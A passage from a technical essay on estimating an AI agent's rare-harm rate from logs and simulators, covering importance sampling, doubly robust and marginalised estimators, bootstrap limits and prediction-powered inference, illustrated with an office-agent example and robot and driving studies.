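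Jiang and Li find strict limits like these too pessimistic in practice and note that people usually assume the error is normally distributed instead. Under that assumption, the limit would be about 0.36%. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) later derived a bound based on the self-normalised estimator, but it applies only to problems with a single decision.

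### The cost of long episodes

Unequal weights waste data. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted episodes that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

This formula gives the office log's 100,000 sessions an effective sample size of about 94,700. For estimating harm, they are only as informative as about 52,000 live sessions with the new agent, because almost two-thirds of the reweighted total comes from 80 harms with a weight of 2.5 each. The formula misses this because it treats weights and outcomes as unrelated, a flaw that Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, and *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) both point out. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, go further and doubt that it is even a reasonable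 approximation. The formula is still useful for showing what happens as episodes get longer.

Suppose every decision in an episode has the probabilities of the ambiguous case. The mean squared weight for one decision is

$$0.8 \times 0.625^2 + 0.2 \times 2.5^2 = 1.5625,$$

and it multiplies with each further decision.

| Decisions per episode | Mean squared weight | What 100,000 episodes are worth |
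|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 64,000 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 10,700 |
| 10 | 87 | 1,150 |
| 20 | 7,500 | 13 |
| 30 | 650,000 | less than 1 |

In an episode of 20 decisions, the old agent typically acts immediately on four, and such an episode has a weight of about 0.02. The new agent typically acts immediately on ten. Only about 260 of the 100,000 logged episodes contain ten or more immediate actions, but on average they account for 59% of the total weight.

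Per-decision weights reduce this problem. If a rare harm is equally likely at each of the 20 steps, whichever action the agent takes, 100,000 episodes are worth about 96 instead of 13. Variance may also be too strict a measure, since much of it comes from weights so rare that they never appear in a real log. Owen describes Chatterjee and Diaconis's less strict criterion, under which the number of episodes needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This number grows more slowly than the variance but still exponentially, from about 87 episodes for 20 decisions in this example to about 5 billion for 100.

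The number of decisions on which the agents differ matters more than the total number of decisions. If they behave identically on 18 of 20 decisions, those 18 ratios are all 1 and the mean squared weight is only 2.4. But a new version of a language model usually changes the probabilities of almost everything it writes, even if only slightly.

The effective sample size calculated from a log can never fall below 1, and it is highest when the log happens to be missing the largest weights. Sometimes it is still low enough to show clearly that an estimate is unreliable. In one of Owen's examples, on the chance that a software project overruns, 10,000 simulated draws had an effective sample size of 4.9, and a single draw had 43% of the weight.

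### Weighting situations instead of sequences

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, argue that the long product is often unnecessary. If two episodes reach the same situation by different routes, what happens next doesn't depend on the route. So it is enough to know how much more often the new agent visits each situation than the old one does. With $d(s)$ for the share of time an agent spends in situation $s$, each logged step gets the weight

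$$\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

This method is called *marginalised importance sampling*. In one example, an agent moves around a ring of positions. The old policy usually steps clockwise, and the new one steps anticlockwise with the same probability. The product of ratios over a long walk varies enormously, but both policies visit every position equally often. The ratio of their visit frequencies is therefore 1, and each weight depends on only one decision.

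The developer can't observe $d_{\text{new}}$ directly. Liu and colleagues use the fact that, over a long run, the new agent's visits to a situation $s'$ must equal its arrivals there from other situations. The correct ratio $\rho(s) = d_{\text{new}}(s)/d_{\text{old}}(s)$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(s)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - \rho(s') \;\middle|\; s'\right] = 0$$

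for every $s'$, where the average runs over logged steps that lead to $s'$. They search for the $\rho$ that comes closest to satisfying all these equations, using a set of test functions to detect violations.

*Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) gives a method for episodes of fixed length. It starts from the opening situations and works forward, using one-decision weights at each step to estimate how often the new agent would be in each situation next. The paper's bound on the mean squared error grows with the cube of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by eight. In the office example, by comparison, going from 10 to 20 decisions multiplied the mean squared weight by 87.

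If an office episode consisted of 20 unrelated ambiguous requests, the agent's earlier choices wouldn't affect the later requests. The mean squared weight would stay at 1.5625, and 100,000 episodes would have an effective sample size of about 64,000 instead of 13. This method estimates the expected number of harms per episode. Estimating the share of episodes with at least one harm also requires the description of each situation to include whether a harm has already occurred.

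The gain depends on assumptions that ordinary importance sampling doesn't make. The log must describe each situation fully enough that earlier events don't help predict what comes next. Some situations must also recur often enough for the developer to estimate the ratio, or a fitted function must be able to represent it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't always better than ordinary importance sampling.

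In early tests on a taxi game with 2,000 states, Liu and colleagues' method was almost as accurate as running the new policy itself, and unlike the ordinary estimators it improved as episodes got longer. But the old policy was a mixture of the new one and a version from 50 rounds earlier in a 1,000-round training run, so the two may have been quite similar. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021) tested later versions on Atari games and simulated robots and found errors that were sometimes many orders of magnitude too large. Their own version, which first learns to predict which situations the new policy will reach, did much better. They prove that its estimate is identical to the one this predictor gives on its own, so the method no longer uses logged data alone.

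More recent work has reduced the assumptions without removing them. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) requires coverage and a fitted function that can represent the true ratio, but not a rich set of test functions. Where coverage fails, the method counts rewards only up to the first situation and action that the log doesn't cover. This gives a cautious lower bound on performance if the developer rewards safe steps, but if the developer counted harms instead, the method would underestimate them.

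For a language model agent, the situation is normally the whole transcript so far, and few transcripts occur twice. The probability of reaching a transcript depends on every earlier action in it, so the ratio of visits equals the product of all the earlier ratios, and the method is no better than multiplying those ratios. To benefit from the method, the developer has to replace the transcript with a summary, such as which files are open and which permissions the user has granted, and assume that nothing else in the transcript affects the risk.

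## The case for doubly robust estimates

The simulator's estimate of the new office agent's harm rate stays at 0.215% however many rollouts the developer runs. The estimate from the reweighted log averages the true 0.315%, but it needs about 6,000 sessions to become more accurate than the simulator's. A doubly robust estimate starts from the simulator's predictions and corrects them with the real outcomes in the log.

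The method comes from statistics, and Dudík and colleagues trace their version to 1976 work on regression. They explain it with a survey that some people don't answer. A statistician can predict the missing answers from age, sex and income, or give more weight to the answers of people who were unlikely to respond. Combining the two gives an unbiased result if either the predictions or the response probabilities are right.

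### Correcting a single decision

Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the chance of harm that the model predicts for action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\hat V(s)$ be the average of these predictions over the new agent's choices. With $w_i$ for the importance weight of session $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat h_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\big(Y_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

To see why one correct part is enough, let $Q$ be the true chance of harm and $\hat\pi_{\text{old}}$ the developer's figure for the old agent's probabilities. The errors in the two parts are

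$$\Delta = \hat Q - Q, \qquad \delta = 1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\hat\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

In any situation, the prediction $\hat V$ is too high by $\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}\,\Delta$. The correction is, on average,

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\hat\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(Q - \hat Q) = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}\,(1-\delta)\,\Delta.$$

Adding the two leaves a bias of $\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}\,\delta\,\Delta$, averaged over situations. The bias is zero if the model is right everywhere ($\Delta = 0$) or the weights are right everywhere ($\delta = 0$). Dudík and colleagues proved this for new policies that always choose the same action in a given situation. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) extended the proof to policies that choose at random.

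For the office agent, the simulator predicts 215 harms per 100,000 sessions. The log then supplies the correction:

| Session | Harms in the log | Harms the simulator predicts for the same sessions | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, asks first | 40 | 40 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, acts at once | 80 | 40 | 2.5 | +100 |

The correction is 100 harms per 100,000 sessions, or 0.1 percentage points, and it brings the estimate to the true 0.315%.

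The proof requires coverage. If the old agent had always asked first, the log would contain no sessions that could correct the 2%, and the doubly robust estimate would be 0.215%, the same as the simulator's.

### When both parts are wrong

Dudík and colleagues concede that an accurate estimate of either part is rare in practice. In their formula, the bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it is very small when both errors are small but can be large when both are large. Suppose nobody recorded the old agent's probabilities, and the developer has to estimate how often it acted immediately on ambiguous requests. The true figure is 20%.

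| Developer's estimate | Simulator | Reweighted log | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 0.215% | 0.315% | 0.315% |
| 25% | 0.215% | 0.277% | 0.295% |
| 10% | 0.215% | 0.512% | 0.415% |
| 5% | 0.215% | 0.911% | 0.615% |

At 25%, the doubly robust estimate is better than either of the other two. At 10%, its error is as large as the simulator's, and at 5% it is three times as large. If the agent had only two possible actions, the developer could avoid this problem by counting how often the old agent took each one. For an agent that writes free text, the probabilities have to come from a fitted model or from a copy of the old agent.

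The correction also fails if the developer fits the model to the same sessions used to correct it. A large neural network can memorise a log. It then predicts every logged outcome exactly, so every difference $Y_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)$ is zero and the correction disappears, however badly the model predicts new sessions. Jiang and Li avoid this without wasting data. They split the log into $k$ parts, use each part to correct a model fitted to the others, and average the $k$ estimates.

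### Why rare harms save almost no data

Doubly robust estimation reduces variance only slightly for the office agent, although its supporters usually advertise it for lower variance. The correction lowers the variance of one session's contribution from about 0.00605 with importance weights alone to about 0.00594, a drop of less than 2%. With it, it takes about 5,900 logged sessions to beat the simulator, instead of about 6,000.

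Dudík and colleagues' variance formula shows why. It splits the variance by source, and one of those sources, the randomness of the outcome itself, is identical with and without a model. In the office example this source accounts for nearly everything. As shares of the reweighted log's variance:

| Source of variance | Reweighted log | Doubly robust, flawed simulator | Doubly robust, perfect model |
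|---|---|---|---|
| Whether harm follows a given action | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Which requests arrive | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Which action the old agent happens to choose | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 98.2% | 97.5% |

Even a perfect model can predict only that acting at once goes wrong 4% of the time, not in which sessions. Each session that does go wrong adds 2.5 × (1 − 0.04) = 2.4 to the corrected sum instead of 2.5, so a handful of harms still dominates the estimate. In a log of 1,000 sessions, the correction can easily make the estimate worse. If the log happens to contain no harm from acting at once, the correction lowers the estimate from 0.215% to about 0.12% on average, which is further from the truth.

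The reduction in variance looks much larger if the developer counts harm-free sessions instead. The variance of the plain reweighted estimate is then about 0.056, and the doubly robust correction removes nine-tenths of it. But a model that always predicts no harm would achieve nearly all of this reduction. Jiang and Li found something similar on the hill-climbing car problem, where a fixed guess in place of a fitted model was enough to beat importance sampling in most comparisons. Published reductions in variance are therefore a poor guide to what a developer will gain when estimating rare harms.

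More detailed records would help reduce the variance. Suppose acting at once causes harm only when a name in the request matches two contacts. Such a match occurs in 5% of ambiguous requests, and acting at once then causes harm 80% of the time, so the overall chance of harm is still 4%. If the log records these matches and the model correctly predicts their effect, the variance falls to about 0.0029, and the developer needs less than half as much data.

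Dudík and colleagues' tests were closer to this favourable case. They took nine data sets in which every example has a known correct label, kept the result of one random guess per example, and used these results to estimate a classifier's error rate. The example and the guess largely determine whether the guess is wrong, so a model can predict much of the result. Over 500 repetitions per data set, reweighting and the doubly robust method were both unbiased, but the doubly robust method had the smaller error. The model alone had a large bias.

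### Many decisions

Jiang and Li extended the method to longer episodes by treating each step as a single decision whose outcome includes everything that follows. Here $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the model's prediction of the chance that the episode's first harm is still to come, $r_t$ is 1 if that harm happens at step $t$, and $w_t$ is the ratio of the two agents' probabilities for that one action. Starting from $\hat h_{H+1} = 0$ and working backwards,

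$$\hat h_t = \hat V(s_t) + w_t\Big(r_t + \hat h_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The estimate for the episode is $\hat h_1$, and the developer averages it over the log. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\hat h_1 = \hat V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_{1:t}\Big[r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Each square bracket measures how much worse the outcome of one step was than the model predicted. It is multiplied by the product of all the ratios up to that step, which is the same product that makes importance sampling unreliable over long episodes.

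With correct weights the estimate is unbiased, and Jiang and Li prove that its variance satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}_t[\hat h_t] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_t[V(s_t)]}_{\text{situation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}_t(w_t\Delta \mid s_t)\big]}_{\text{choice of action}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[w_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{t+1}(r_t)\big]}_{\text{harm at this step}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[w_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{t+1}(\hat h_{t+1})\big]}_{\text{later steps}}.$$

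The subscript on $\mathrm{Var}_t$ and $\mathbb{E}_t$ means that everything before step $t$ is held fixed. At each step, the model's error $\Delta$ affects only the variance from the choice of action. A better model does not reduce the variance from the environment's randomness, and the squared weights magnify that variance at every later step.

When a rare harm is equally likely at every step of the episodes of 20 ambiguous decisions, whichever action the agent takes, per-decision importance sampling makes 100,000 episodes worth about 96 live ones. They are still worth about 96 with the doubly robust correction and a perfect model.

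No other unbiased estimator can do better without further assumptions. Jiang and Li prove this with the *Cramér–Rao lower bound*, a standard result that puts a floor under the variance of every unbiased estimator. They treat the whole history of an episode as its situation, and assume that the developer knows nothing about the environment's responses beyond what the log shows. A rough count explains the result:

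1. Take a history $x$ that ends with an action. A log of $n$ episodes contains about $n\,p_{\text{old}}(x)$ records of what happened next.
2. An average over those records has a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(V \mid x)\,/\,n\,p_{\text{old}}(x)$.
3. The new agent reaches $x$ with probability $p_{\text{new}}(x)$, so this uncertainty adds $\mathrm{Var}(V \mid x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)^2 / n\,p_{\text{old}}(x)$ to the variance of the final estimate.

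Adding up all histories, along with the variation in opening situations, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat h) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}\Big[w_{1:t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\Big],$$

and the doubly robust estimator with a perfect model has exactly this variance. A language model agent whose situation is its full transcript fits these conditions closely. To get more out of its logs, a developer has to accept some bias or assume more about the environment.

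### Accepting some bias

In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) accept some bias. Their *weighted doubly robust* estimator divides each weight $w_{1:t}$ by the sum of that step's weights over all episodes, as self-normalised importance sampling does. In their simulations, it always had a lower mean squared error than the other estimators that used importance weights throughout, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

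In small logs, dividing by the sum of the weights pulls the estimate towards the old agent's performance. With a log of one office session, the weight is always 1, so on average the estimate equals the old agent's real rate plus the change that the simulator predicts, 0.21% + (0.215% − 0.17%) = 0.255%. This is too low, as the estimate usually will be when the new agent is more dangerous. When episodes are long, even a log of 100,000 episodes can behave like a very small one.

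Thomas and Brunskill also built two small problems to show when a model helps. In ModelFail, the fitted model converges to the wrong answer, so its error stops falling while the weighted doubly robust error continues to shrink. In ModelWin, the model quickly becomes correct and has lower error than the doubly robust estimate. The doubly robust estimate does worse there because the environment is random, so outcomes differ from even a perfect model's predictions at each step, and large weights magnify those differences.

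Their second estimator, MAGIC, tries to get the best of both. It truncates the doubly robust sum after $j$ steps:

$$g_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat V\big(s_1^{(i)}\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{j}\tilde w_{1:t}^{(i)}\Big[r_t^{(i)} + \hat V\big(s_{t+1}^{(i)}\big) - \hat Q\big(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the weight after dividing by the sum. With $j = 0$ this is the model's estimate, and with $j = H$ it is the weighted doubly robust one. In between, real outcomes correct the first $j$ steps, while the weights are still moderate, and the model supplies the rest. MAGIC mixes several of these estimates in proportions $x_j$ that add up to 1, choosing the proportions that minimise

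$$\Big(\sum_j x_j b_j\Big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j x_j g_j\Big),$$

where $b_j$ is the bias of $g_j$.

Calculating the biases would require the true answer, so Thomas and Brunskill estimate them. They place a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate and use the distance from $g_j$ to the interval as the bias of $g_j$. When data are scarce, the interval is wide and most $g_j$ fall inside it. Their estimated biases are then zero, and MAGIC relies on the model.

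In a test where the model was unreliable early in each episode and accurate later, MAGIC beat both the model and the weighted doubly robust estimator. A version of MAGIC that could mix only those two did relatively poorly. On the ModelWin test, MAGIC was nearly as accurate as the model.

This approach is weak when harms are rare, because the interval is only as good as the estimate it surrounds. In a log of 1,000 office sessions with no harm from acting at once, the doubly robust estimate is usually below the simulator's 0.215%. The interval then either includes the simulator's figure, so the simulator's bias is counted as zero, or lies entirely below it, which makes the simulator look too pessimistic when it is in fact too optimistic. The order of the steps also matters, because if an agent's irreversible actions come mostly at the end of a session, the model supplies the most important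 part of the estimate.

### Fitting the model for its job

Models normally learn to predict well on the log, and so they concentrate on whatever the old agent did most. Farajtabar and colleagues instead fit the model to minimise the variance of the final doubly robust estimate. They call the method *more robust doubly robust*, or MRDR. If the new agent always picks one action, the fitting uses only logged decisions that match its choice, and weights each squared error by

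$$\frac{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^2} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

A matching action that the old agent took 20% of the time then counts 64 times as much as one it took 80% of the time. With the usual importance weighting, it would count four times as much.

Farajtabar and colleagues compared the methods on five reinforcement learning tasks. Their errors with the largest logs were:

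| Task | Episodes | Model alone | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | MRDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelFail | 512 | 0.072 | 0.395 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| ModelWin | 512 | 0.062 | 0.556 | 0.897 | 0.668 |
| Maze | 2,048 | 1.78 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Mountain Car | 2,048 | 10.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Cart Pole | 512 | 3.80 | 0.310 | 0.085 | 0.079 |

MRDR improved on the ordinary doubly robust estimate every time, but on ModelWin the model alone was more than ten times as accurate. For the office agent, choosing the model differently would gain almost nothing, since no choice can remove more than 2.5% of the reweighted log's variance.

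### Assuming more about the environment

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. They can then replace the long product $w_{1:t}$ with the ratio of how often the two agents reach a situation and take an action there at step $t$, as marginalised importance sampling does:

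$$\hat h_{\text{DRL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\hat V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat\mu_t(s_t,a_t)\Big[r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big), \qquad \mu_t = \frac{d_{\text{new},t}(s,a)}{d_{\text{old},t}(s,a)}.$$

*Double reinforcement learning* is named for the two things the developer has to learn, the predictions $\hat Q$ and the ratios $\hat\mu$. The method fits both on one part of the log and applies them to another.

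Kallus and Uehara show that, without the assumption, the lowest achievable variance generally grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The assumption lowers this minimum to at most the largest ratio $\mu$ times the square of the number of decisions (for rewards between 0 and 1). Their estimator reaches the minimum in large samples, but marginalised importance sampling on its own doesn't. The two fitted parts can be fairly inaccurate, because only the product of their errors matters. It is enough for each error to shrink slightly faster than the fourth root of the sample size grows. With 16 times as much data, each part's error then roughly halves, while the error of the final estimate falls to a quarter.

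A developer who has the old agent's exact probabilities loses a guarantee by switching to this method. With those probabilities, ordinary doubly robust weights are exactly right, so the estimate converges on the truth however bad the model is. With the new method, the developer still has to estimate the ratios $\mu$, so that guarantee no longer holds. Kallus and Uehara describe the ordinary estimator as more robust in this case, though its variance is usually higher. As with marginalised importance sampling, the developer gains nothing if the situation is the full transcript.

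For agents that run indefinitely, Kallus and Uehara's *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) also assumes that the environment's rules don't change over time. One long enough record can then be enough, provided the process doesn't get stuck in one part of the environment. If the rules do change, evaluation is possible in general only when the two policies are similar enough. In *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019), Tang, Feng and colleagues derived a related estimator by starting from the ratios and adding predictions to reduce their bias. The remaining bias is again an average product of two errors, and they warn that the variance may not fall.

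### Confidence limits that use a model

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, use models and the *bootstrap* to calculate limits on a policy's performance. They draw episodes at random from the log, with repeats allowed, until they have a new log of the same size. They do this 2,000 times, compute an estimate from each new log, and take the 5th percentile as a lower limit on performance. For a harm rate, the developer would take the 95th percentile as an upper limit. In one version the estimate comes from a model refitted to each new log, and in the other it is the weighted doubly robust estimate.

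In two simulated tasks, both versions gave tighter limits with less data than importance sampling did. The limits were wrong about as often as intended or less, except with extremely small logs. But the bootstrap doesn't guarantee the intended error rate for a log of any given size, and Hanna and colleagues call such limits "semi-safe". Rare harms are a particular problem because if a log contains no harm from acting at once, none of the 2,000 logs resampled from it will contain one either.

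They also tested a model of the wrong type, one that couldn't represent the true motion in a task where an agent steers around cliffs. The limit from the model alone settled on the wrong value. It was too cautious here, but a different wrong model could have made the policy look safer than it was. The weighted doubly robust limit eventually recovered, but until the log was large it was worse than the limit from weighted importance sampling, which uses no model.

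Hanna and colleagues therefore suggest testing a model on held-out data with importance weights, so that errors count in proportion to how often the new policy would encounter them. In the office example, the weighting raises the share of sessions in which the agent acts at once from 2% to 5%. They recommend the model-based limit if the model passes such a test, the doubly robust limit if the model's quality is unknown, and importance sampling if the model is poor. When safety requires a strict guarantee and there is enough data, they prefer exact limits like those of Thomas and colleagues.

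These recommendations assume that the developer can calculate useful weights. If the new agent always takes its most likely action, an episode's weight drops to zero as soon as the old agent does something else. If nobody knows how the old agent chose its actions, the developer may be unable to calculate any weights. In both cases, Hanna and colleagues use the model without the correction.

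## Correcting a simulator with paired real trials

A developer who can't calculate importance weights can still correct a simulator by running the new agent on a few real cases and repeating each case in the simulator. These *paired trials* show how far off the simulator was. They require neither an older agent's log nor any action probabilities, so they work for an agent whose inner workings nobody can inspect. However, the real trials can cause harm, which gives the developer a reason to keep them few.

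### The simulated average plus a rectifier

Suppose there are $n$ paired trials and $k$ further cases that the developer runs only in the simulator. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if real trial $i$ ended in harm and 0 if not, let $G_i$ be the simulator's result for the same case, and let $G'_j$ be its result for simulated-only case $j$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the simulated average and add the average gap between reality and simulation, which they call the *rectifier*:

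$$\hat h_{\text{PP}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - G_i)}_{\text{rectifier}}.$$

If both sets of cases are random draws from the same population, the simulator has the same expected result $g$ on each. The estimate's expected value is then $g + (h - g) = h$, the true harm rate, however inaccurate the simulator is.

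The two averages come from separate cases, so their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat h_{\text{PP}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - G)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{k}.$$

An estimate from real trials alone would have a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. With plenty of simulations, the correction helps if $Y - G$ varies less than $Y$ does, so the simulator has to predict which cases go wrong. A simulator that gets the average right but predicts the wrong cases increases the variance. If the simulator underestimates the risk by the same amount in every case, the rectifier removes the error.

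The same formula can correct an automated grader, such as the language model that Williams and colleagues used to label bad replies. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes this use, in which a small set of human judgements corrects a large set of automatic ones.

### Choosing how much weight to give the simulator

A coefficient $\beta$ lets the developer rely on the simulator more or less:

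$$\hat h_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \beta\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the prediction-powered estimate, and with $\beta = 0$ it is the average of the real trials. The bracket measures whether the real trials happened to get easy cases. If the simulator predicts fewer harms for the cases in the real trials than for the other cases, the estimate goes up. Statisticians call this kind of correction a *control variate*. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalence between control variates and prediction-powered inference.

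Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, derive the best coefficient. For a fixed $\beta$ the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \frac{2\beta}{n}\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G) + \beta^2\,\frac{n+k}{nk}\,\mathrm{Var}(G).$$

This is a quadratic in $\beta$, and it is lowest at

$$\beta^* = \frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

Putting $\beta^*$ back in, with $\rho$ for the correlation between real and simulated results, gives

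$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat h_{\beta^*}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{n+k}\right)\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

In the second version, the simulator explains a share $\rho^2$ of the variation, which averages out over all $n+k$ cases. The rest averages out over the $n$ real trials only, and no number of simulations reduces it. With ten simulated-only cases per pair ($k = 10n$), and real and simulated results that vary equally:

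| Correlation | Variance with the best coefficient (real trials alone = 100%) | Real trials that 100 pairs replace | Variance with a coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26% | 379 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 180 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 129 | 110% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 101 | 190% |

The correlation also affects how to divide a budget between pairs and simulated-only cases. If a real trial costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, Luo and colleagues' formula gives about 20 simulated-only cases per pair at a correlation of 0.9, about 5 at 0.5, and practically none at 0.1. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of real results a study needs, and warns that researchers who count predictions as real results will plan to collect too few real ones.

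In practice the developer has to estimate $\beta$ from the pairs. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) describes a way to do this automatically, but estimating $\beta$ adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed data, the tuned estimate is always worse than real trials alone if the correlation is zero. Song and colleagues put the break-even point at a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.13 for 60 pairs and 0.07 for 200.

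### A live trial of the office agent

Suppose the developer releases the new office agent for 1,000 sessions, repeats each one in the flawed simulator, and simulates 10,000 more. An estimate from the live sessions alone has a standard deviation of 0.177 percentage points.

| Estimate | Correlation | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Live sessions alone | | 0.177 |
| One simulated outcome per session, coefficient of 1 | 0.01 | 0.233 |
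| Simulated chance of harm per session, best coefficient | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| The same, with a simulator that knows the user's contacts | 0.71 | 0.130 |

A single simulated outcome is nearly useless here, because simulated harms rarely occur in the same sessions as real ones. Averaging many rollouts of the same session raises the correlation with real outcomes to 0.15, but the gain is still tiny. A perfect simulator would do no better, because the type of request and the agent's choice explain only about 2% of the variation in harm.

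The last row uses the earlier variation in which acting at once goes wrong only if a name matches two contacts. A simulator that copies each user's contact list can identify which sessions are dangerous. Even if it underestimates the danger by half, the coefficient compensates for that. The choice of what to copy from the real case into the simulated one therefore matters more than the accuracy of the simulator's average.

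Even the best of these estimates has a larger error than the uncorrected simulator, which is off by 0.1 points. Getting a smaller error than the simulator's takes about 1,700 live sessions with the contact lists and ten simulations per session, or about 3,100 live sessions without a simulator. But the developer needs real trials to find out how far off the simulator is.

### Cars and a walking robot

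Luo and colleagues took 138 intersection events from road tests of a self-driving system, rebuilt each one in a simulator, and simulated 781 more. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995. The simulations cut the variance of the estimated average by 82.9%; matching that accuracy without them would have taken about 807 real events. With only 781 extra simulations, even a perfect correlation would have cut the variance by just 85%. In the other three comparisons, which covered curved roads and how well the car kept to its lane, the variance fell by between 69.5% and 81.7%.

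These conditions were favourable because each simulated event replayed two seconds of the recorded drive before simulating the next eight, so the real and simulated cars started in the same situation with the same vehicles around them. Distance can also be measured in every event, whereas most events contain no crash. When Luo and colleagues used a driving simulation to predict the results of one that required more compute, the correlation at intersections was only about 0.43 for whether the car came within one second of a collision.

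Their test on a four-legged robot went much worse. They measured how closely the robot followed velocity commands in 200 paired trials and 400 simulated-only ones. The correlation between the simulated and real errors was 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%. They then trained a small neural network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62.

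However, Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 200 pairs to train the network. They calculate that at the higher correlation, 145 pairs are as good as 200 real trials. Adding the 50 training pairs brings the total to 195, so the network saved only five real trials. The measured variance fell by about 6% at best.

Two approaches avoid this loss. In the driving simulations, a network trained entirely on other types of scene still improved the correlation without using up any pairs. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, split the real data into parts and rotate them, as Jiang and Li do, so every real result serves both purposes. They found this consistently better than setting some of the data aside for training.

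### Robot arms and guaranteed intervals

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply the rectifier to robot arms and call their method SureSim. The robot's task was to pick up toy kitchen items, and each attempt received a score between 0 and 1. They tested a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, and $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model they had trained further on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials and between 700 and 2,100 extra simulations.

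| Policy | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
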